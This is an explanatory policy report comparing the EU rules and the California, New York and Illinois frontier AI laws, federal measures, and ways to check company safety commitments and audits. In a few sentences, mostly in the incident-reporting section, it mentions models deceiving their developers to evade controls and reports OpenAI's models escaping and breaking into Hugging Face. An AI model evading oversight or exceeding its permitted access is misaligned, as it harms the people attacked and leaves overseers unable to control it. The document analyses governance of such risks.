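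This sensibly avoids repeating months of work for a small update. Comparing the new model with a properly assessed one also makes it harder for a series of small changes to add up unnoticed. But the comparison relies on quick benchmarks, which can miss hidden abilities. The provider makes the comparison first, so the Commission may learn of a bad judgement only after the model is on the market.

### Three state laws

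California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier models, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

The table compares AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, with the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

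| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Internal use | The framework must cover it; the state gets confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
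| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |

The laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "a de facto national compliance standard", but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". "National standard" fits the scope clauses better, since a developer that meets one state's compute and revenue thresholds meets them all. Deadlines and audit requirements differ between states, so "patchwork" fits them better. A company can deal with most of the differences by following the strictest version everywhere.

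New York's law originally also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment dropped that clause. It also replaced a test of developers' compute with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Distilled models like B can now fall outside all three laws.

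The revenue test leaves out a well-funded laboratory that has little to sell. A startup that raised $5 billion, trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earned $20 million would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about any model it releases, such as the model's intended uses, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. The civil penalties in all three laws also apply only to large developers, so the state would have trouble punishing the startup for ignoring the duties it does have. A test based on research spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would cover it.

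The laws do better on releases that companies call previews or limit to a few partners. A frontier developer has to publish its report before or when it lets outsiders use a new model, unless those outsiders are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. If its model passed the compute threshold, Google couldn't have justified publishing a full report 34 days late by calling the first version experimental. A release to 150 trusted organisations would also require a report.

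A developer has to report on an updated model if it is "substantially modified", but the developer's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial, so it can set a high threshold. The EU's treatment of updates gives developers less discretion.

All three laws partly cover internal models. A large developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. It also has to review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. The state receives summaries of these assessments, but the public doesn't, because the laws exempt them from open-records requests. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year with the state's knowledge but without reporting it publicly.

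The reporting rules leave out some serious incidents too. Most of what counts as a "critical safety incident" involves death, injury or enormous damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit the deception. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in under that exception, but a company could plausibly argue that its model had escaped and hacked someone without deceiving anyone.

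All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition leaves harm that builds up one user at a time, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, to other laws.

### Liability for a company's own framework

SB 53 mostly lets a large developer decide what to promise. The company must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds, uses outside testers, protects its models from theft and handles internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. But the company must "comply with" the framework, so breaking a promise published there is a violation.

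Suppose a developer's framework requires two outside teams to test each new frontier model, but the company releases a model after only one team has finished. Critics could complain under the Seoul commitments, but under SB 53 the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, even if the model was safe. Nobody else can bring that case, so enforcement depends on the office's staff and priorities.

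The company would also violate the law if it made a materially false or misleading statement about whether it had followed the framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. That exception doesn't excuse the skipped test.

The risk is that companies will promise less. A lawyer might well advise changing "two outside teams will test each model" to "we may use outside teams where appropriate", a promise that is much harder to break. The company can make such a change at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Having to publish reasons that may be embarrassing is some protection, but the state can't reject them for being weak.

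The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows where a case could become difficult. OpenAI put a narrower reading of its framework in a system card, and a court would have to decide whether that reading clarified what the framework already meant or materially modified it. OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and an explanation only if the reading was a material modification.

Under SB 53, a company that advertised a strict policy and secretly followed a weak one would be taking a legal risk, whichever document it had labelled as its framework. Some critics worry that a company can write one framework for the law and a more ambitious one for the public. But the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which could include the more ambitious policy. Its ban on misleading statements also applies to what a developer says about managing catastrophic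 risk in general.

Illinois adds an annual audit, starting in 2028. A large developer must pay an independent auditor to examine whether it has complied with the law. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the law's requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

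An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits, but not until 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law doesn't require audits. Illinois's date for audits is two years earlier than the one in California's draft, so it may be hard to find enough qualified auditors.

The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which suggests they considered the audits bearable. Their support may also mean that the audits are not very demanding, because the auditor mainly checks the company against rules the company wrote. An auditor could find that a company complied perfectly with a framework whose thresholds were far too high, though the auditor can recommend better procedures where the company has departed from the law.

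### Three invented developers

Harbour, Meadow and Quarry all make general-purpose chatbots and sell them in both the EU and California. Harbour trains its model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had $2 billion in revenue last year. Meadow trains its model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and had $800 million in revenue. Quarry takes an open model that someone else trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it further with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

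| Developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Systemic-risk duties: 3 × 10²⁶ is 30 times the threshold | All duties: above 10²⁶ FLOP and above $500 million |
| Meadow | Systemic-risk duties: 4 × 10²⁵ is four times the threshold | No duties: below 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Quarry | Systemic-risk duties as a modifier: it adds 40% of the original compute | No duties: at most 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

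Harbour is clearly covered. In California it has to publish and follow a framework, report on new models when it releases them, and send summaries about internal use to the state. For one breach of its framework it could owe $1 million, or 0.05% of its $2 billion revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of revenue, or $60 million.

Meadow's revenue doesn't matter in California, because the revenue test separates large frontier developers from smaller ones and Meadow isn't a frontier developer. But if Meadow adds more than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of later training to its existing model, the total passes 10²⁶ and every duty for large developers applies. In the EU, Meadow could try to show that its model is well behind the most advanced ones, but it would have to comply while the Commission considered the evidence.

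One third of the original model's compute is 10²⁵ FLOP. Quarry used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it, so Quarry becomes the provider of the modified model. The original model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes that it had systemic risk, and the presumption carries over to Quarry's version. If Quarry didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would instead be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which Quarry also exceeds. Releasing the modified model under an open licence wouldn't exempt Quarry from a provider's obligations.

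California's law gives the opposite result for Quarry, whether or not the original developer's training run counts. Quarry's own training used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Including the original developer's run brings the total to 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still less than half the threshold.

The counting method would matter if the open model were larger. Say the original took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Quarry added 2 × 10²⁵. In the EU, Quarry would not become a provider, because it would have added only 22% of the original computing power. In California, the combined total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would make the result look like a frontier model. However, SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that Quarry shouldn't have to count work done by someone else. On that reading, neither law would give Quarry any duties, even though the model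 would be very powerful.

The tenfold difference between the thresholds explains most of these results. A developer like Meadow, with a strong model and plenty of revenue, falls between them. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions, and it should prefer tests that outsiders can verify. Any change would then need the legislature's approval. In the EU, the Commission can adjust the threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, so Europe should be able to correct a badly set threshold faster.

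### Federal testing and export controls

The federal government has no comparable law. It tests models mainly through agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release.

These agreements can produce useful evidence, such as CAISI's results on GPT-5.3-Codex. But they cover only companies that agree to take part, and the announcement gave the testers no power to delay a release. They also depend on a shared idea of which new models are "major", so a company could leave out a model it considered a small update.

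The government has also used compulsory powers against particular models, as with the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain how these controls could restrict Anthropic's own staff.

The government can impose export controls quickly because it doesn't need to pass a new law or prove that a model belongs to a general class. But they are a poor substitute for testing. They restrict access by nationality, so an American with bad intentions could still use the model. An order that names two models also doesn't automatically cover a competitor's equally capable one.

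Critics of the June 2026 executive order think it has created a licensing regime in practice. A company that stays out of the review may already lose federal contracts, and the export measures, which came ten days after President Trump signed the order, showed that officials could also restrict a company's best models directly. A developer that depends on foreign customers might reasonably decide to get the government's approval first.

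The contrary view is that the review isn't a licence. A licence permits something that would otherwise be illegal, and American developers don't break the order if they release a model that officials haven't reviewed. The review also reportedly affects only a few companies. The export controls can't have punished Anthropic for refusing the review, because officials didn't finish designing it until August.

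The contrary view is right about the law. Whether it is right about practice depends on how officials respond when a company with a covered model declines the review and releases the model anyway. The review is voluntary if officials do nothing, but the critics have a much better case if officials impose export controls or cancel its contracts. The framework's secrecy makes this harder to judge, because outsiders may never learn that a company declined.

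### Federal bills and the state laws

In September, President Trump ordered a proposal for a federal definition of "super intelligence", which was due by 28 November. A definition has no effect on developers until some duty depends on it. The administration uses the term for AI in general, so if Congress attached duties to it without adding a threshold, those duties could cover far more than frontier AI.

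Anthropic's October draft bill uses the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws. Those laws refer to a "material" risk, but the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was imminent. A model that might help someone build a weapon next year could pose a material risk that isn't imminent.

A federal law could also remove existing coverage. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration has pushed to replace state rules with a single national approach. California would also let developers follow suitable federal rules on incident reports instead of the state's. Illinois would accept federal rules as a substitute only if they required equivalent independent audits, but Congress could still override the Illinois law without meeting that condition.

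SB 53 also doesn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The contracts that the June 2026 national security memorandum calls for could forbid a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the army. If one did, California couldn't penalise the company for keeping the army's version running, even if its framework promised to withdraw such models. The New York and Illinois laws have no matching clause, so the company might break its framework under those laws by honouring the contract.

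## How to check what a commitment really covers

Checking a commitment means finding out which of a company's models and products it covers, and then whether the company did what it promised for them. People often confuse these two questions. A company can publish excellent safety reports on its best model without having promised anything about its other products.

An outside reader, a board member and an auditor can all use the same method. They differ mainly in which records they can see.

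### A method for outsiders, boards and auditors

The first step is to save a dated copy of the commitment and of every document it refers to, because companies edit their web pages. The checker can then judge each model by the version in force when the company had to meet it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, so anyone checking a training run from that January needs the older version. The signing date also matters. Apple joined the 2023 White House commitments in July 2024, a year after the first seven companies.

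The next step is to list everything the company ran or released in a fixed period, such as a calendar year. An outsider can build most of this list from app stores, release notes and the model lists that companies publish for developers. A board or an auditor can trace each large training run forward to a model and find out who uses it, and trace each product back to the model behind it. A training run that leads to no listed model may have produced an internal one, and a product that can't be traced to a tested model may be running on one the safety team never examined.

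The next step is to mark each item in, out or unclear, and to copy down the words that decide it. Each duty needs its own marks, since a document's security promise may cover every model while its testing promise covers only major releases. Two people should mark the list without seeing each other's answers. If they still disagree about an item after rereading the text, it should be marked "unclear".

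The last step is to look for proof that the company carried out each duty for each item marked "in". The statement "we red-team our models" in a blog post is weak evidence about any particular model. A dated report that names the version and the outside testers is much better, and confirmation from the testers is better still. A duty with no evidence is best recorded as "no evidence found" rather than "not done", since the company may have carried it out without publishing proof.

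Suppose a company promised to have outsiders test every "major" model before release, and it released five models this year. Two have reports that name the outside testers. A third has such a report, but the company published it eight days after the release. A fourth has no report, and the company called the fifth a minor update. A fair assessment would count two as kept, one as probably kept (the testing may have finished before the report came out), one as lacking evidence and one as unclear. A single score of "two out of five" would omit the differences among the last three.

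### What the White House signatories could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest check of this kind on the 2023 pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and answered all 30 for each of the 16 signatories.

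Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, so a leak or a news story could not change a score.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined by then, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Members may have scored higher because they behave better, or just because they publish more.

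| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The paper's summary gives 17% for model weights instead of 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Model weights were the companies' worst result with either figure.

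The 92% average for marking content is inflated because Wang and colleagues counted the half of signatories that didn't make models that produce audio or images as having kept the promise. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was about 84%. Wang and colleagues accept that the commitment on model weights made little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models, but they still gave a zero to any company that had published nothing on it. A checker can avoid both problems by adding "doesn't apply" as a possible answer and leaving those cases out of the average.

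For questions about a particular model, Wang and colleagues handled the scope clause by scoring the company's flagship, meaning its most prominent or capable model at the end of 2024. They reasoned that the September 2023 text refers to each company's most advanced model and that the July text names several flagships. They acknowledge that other models may also be in scope.

That is a sensible way to compare 16 companies, but it doesn't check whether the pledges cover each model. Some flagships may not have been ahead of the industry frontier, so a company could score low for not doing something the July text never required of it. A company could also document its flagship perfectly, release five weaker models with no documents, and still score 100%. The 53% therefore measures how much companies could show for their best models and general practices, not the share of their products that the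 pledges cover.

It can also be unclear whether a company's evidence covers its AI systems. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as proof that it had kept one commitment, but it got no credit because it hadn't specified that the scheme included its AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done. The page is a good place to start looking for proof, though it is the company's own account.

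### How strong the written frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed what companies promised rather than what they did. They scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

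Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing practices of all twelve would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices in this area would together score 75%, but the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Governance is also probably the easiest part to fix, because a company can appoint a risk officer without new research.

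Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its commitment. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

The benchmark is demanding because aviation has had decades to develop its practices. The scores also depend on what companies wrote, and mostly on whether they included a commitment at all. A company's behavior could be much better or worse than its written framework.

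That explains how Anthropic could score 80% in one study and 34% in the other. It had published evidence for most of what it promised in 2023, but its framework fell well short of what people expect from a nuclear operator. An average of the two scores would have no clear meaning.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F, at a time when only four companies had published frameworks. These grades are quicker to read than 65 scores, but less useful to a company deciding what to change.

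Both scoring studies are older than the September 2026 Accord and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% score applies to a document that Anthropic has since replaced. A newer assessment is more useful if it names the version it scored. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is worth consulting because the index also covers conduct outside the frameworks.

### What public evidence can't show

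A company may have good security but sensibly avoid describing it in detail, since the details would help a thief. It may also have given a government information that it isn't free to publish. A zero from Wang and colleagues therefore means that they found no adequate public proof, and some companies with zeros may have kept their promises.

A published test result doesn't show that the test was hard enough, or that the company reported every test it ran. Outsiders also can't list all of a company's internal models, so any public count of what the company leaves out is probably too low.

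Public evidence rarely shows whether a commitment changed anything. All 16 signatories published their models' capabilities, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Comparing a company's practices before and after it signed would be more useful. If it began outside testing a month after signing, the pledge may have helped, though new customers or a new law could also explain the change.

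### Three coverage figures for one company

Suppose a company has ten products and its testing commitment covers three of them. Those three have 60 million of the company's 400 million users, and the models behind them used 90% of its training compute. The company's coverage is then 30% by number of products, 15% by users, or 90% by training compute.

| Coverage | Calculation | Question it answers |
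|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 of 10 products | How much of the product range has a promise attached? |
| 15% | 60 million of 400 million users | How much of the company's use takes place under the promise? |
| 90% | Share of training compute | How much of the company's large-scale training does the promise reach? |

All three figures are correct, and the company will probably quote the 90%. That figure is the best one for a promise about weapons or the theft of model weights, because the models that cost the most to train usually have the most dangerous abilities. It can still be misleading, since the other 10% could include a distilled model or a small biology model. For a promise about emotional dependence or bad medical advice, the 15% is much more relevant.

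The 30% figure is the easiest to manipulate. If the company merged its seven uncovered products into two apps, the commitment would cover 60% of its products (3 of 5) but protect no more people than before.

Someone who uses two of the apps is counted twice in the user figures. If most of the 60 million also use an uncovered app, few people have the promised protection in every app they use. Anyone worried about children should also calculate the share for young users separately, since they may be concentrated in one uncovered product.

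When it is unclear whether a commitment covers some products, each coverage figure becomes a range. For example, if two of the seven products counted as uncovered, with 100 million users between them, might be in scope on a generous reading, coverage is 30% to 50% of products and 15% to 40% of users. A range that wide is a good reason to ask the company to state in writing which products it thinks the commitment covers.

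The last step is to check which covered products the company can show it tested. If it can show this for only one of the three, and that product has 20 million users, the commitment covers 15% of users but the evidence covers only 5%.

### How coverage shrinks unnoticed

Coverage can fall even if nobody edits the commitment. If the three covered products still have 60 million users next year but the company's total has grown to 600 million, coverage by users drops from 15% to 10%. Repeating the calculation every year by the same method would show the drop.

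| Change | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| A covered product gets a new name | It disappears from the list, but its users move to something very similar |
| The company labels a new model a preview or a minor update | The model has many users and no full report |
| The threshold moves | A test result that led to a review last year leads to none this year |
| The company edits its policy | "Will" becomes "may" between two saved copies |
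| The company reinterprets an old rule | A note in a system card exempts the model it describes |
| A harm moves to another document | The new document has no power to stop a release |
| Work moves to a partner or subsidiary | A similar model appears under another company's name |

Edits to a policy are the easiest changes to detect, because software can compare two saved copies in seconds. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. They argue that, without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a retreat from the commitment.

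Some deletions are harmless. A company might remove a promise because a law now imposes the same duty. The checker should then confirm that the law covers the same models, since a compute threshold in the law could exclude a small model that the old promise covered.

### What the Accord's auditors and boards could verify

The Accord's outside auditors have to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted by The Western Journal. An auditor with good access could verify much of this. They could pick 50 alerts from the monitoring system and check what staff did about each one, stage a harmless break-in attempt to see whether anyone noticed, and compare the list of monitored models with computer records of which models ran.

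Only the last of these checks would find a model that the company had left out. The Accord doesn't define which models it covers and doesn't clearly require this check. Without it, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended at a company that monitors only one in ten of its models.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might even assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. But the omissions are real, and a buyer relying on an audit report would want to know about them.

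Desai wants each report to explain which safeguards the auditor examined and which they excluded. The list of exclusions may be the most useful part for someone checking coverage. She also thinks an audit needs both people who can attack a model and people who can audit a company's internal controls, since either group may know little about the other's work. One new service, from the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and a partner called AIUC, combines a standard controls audit with technical tests of AI agents. It repeats the tests every quarter, which makes sense because the products change so often.

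CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, a month before their deadline for minimum control standards. An auditor could therefore start work before there is any standard to audit against. By February, an outsider may be able to confirm that a company hired an auditor, but probably not that its controls work.

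The board committee could find out more than the auditor. It receives reports from both the internal teams and the outside auditor, and it has to make sure that the company fixes any problems. A determined committee could demand the full list of models, including unreleased ones, ask who decided to exclude each model that is out of scope, and have the auditor test a few of the excluded models.

None of the Accord's four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor or committee finds, whereas Illinois will require public summaries of its audits from 2028. A signatory could still publish one page a year stating how many models it ran, how many the auditor examined and how many serious problems it hasn't fixed, which would reveal very little to a competitor.

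### When a broken promise counts as deception

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the Accord and that President Trump called it "morally binding". But a company that breaks a public promise may still break consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Cato Institute sees this as a possible way to punish signatories that break their promises.

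Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC's best-known case about promises involved Facebook. In 2011 the agency accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled by accepting an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken that order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so the large penalty came only after Facebook was accused of breaking the order.

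The wording of a promise can greatly affect an FTC case about it. If a company advertises that "an outside laboratory tests every model in our app before release", one untested model would make the claim false. If it instead promises "robust controls for our frontier models", the FTC would have to establish which models are frontier models and what counts as robust, and the company could reply that the model in question was never a frontier model. A court might also decide that "robust" is too vague to be a factual claim.

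Under the same policy statement, a company can be liable for a vague claim if reasonable consumers could understand it in two ways and one of them is false. If an app's sales page claims that "our models are independently audited", many customers would assume this includes the model in the app. A narrow definition in a separate policy might not help the company much. It is harder to argue that consumers relied on a pledge made to the White House, because few of them will have read it.

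Materiality could also be an obstacle. A parent choosing a chatbot probably cares whether it has the promised protections for teenagers, but may never have thought about the theft of model weights. Promises about the future are also harder to use than claims about the present. In the White House statement reported by CNA, the companies "aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January, so a meeting in February would hardly count as deception.

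The FTC can avoid some of these problems by arguing that a practice was unfair. It then has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. An unfairness case doesn't require a promise, so a company can't escape it with a narrow scope clause.

The Cato Institute worries that the government has too much discretion here. Nobody has settled who decides whether controls are robust, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. A company that can't predict the answers may make its next commitment even vaguer.

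### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* that the agency had opened the inquiry that summer.

The most detailed account comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. This person said the FTC was examining whether the companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, would probably look at consumer harm from rogue AI systems, and planned to send formal demands for information and seek testimony from top executives. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior FTC official confirmed part of this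 to ABC News, including that formal demands could follow.

The Accord can't have been the reason for the inquiry, because the same unnamed person said the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, more than two months before the signing. Investigators could still compare the companies' older promises with what happened that year, but the FTC hadn't disclosed whether they were doing so. According to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, the FTC also hadn't said as of 1 October whether it had found any violation.

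It is hard to predict how far the FTC will go. Duball notes that when President Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, attended the White House meeting. A week earlier, he had suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause, because AI is a tool and nobody blames a tool for doing what it was told. That reasoning fits a case about unfair practices better than one about broken promises.

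The FTC could use formal demands to get the information outside checkers most lack, such as a company's own record of which models it treated as covered and who made each decision. The public might not see those records, because the FTC normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case.
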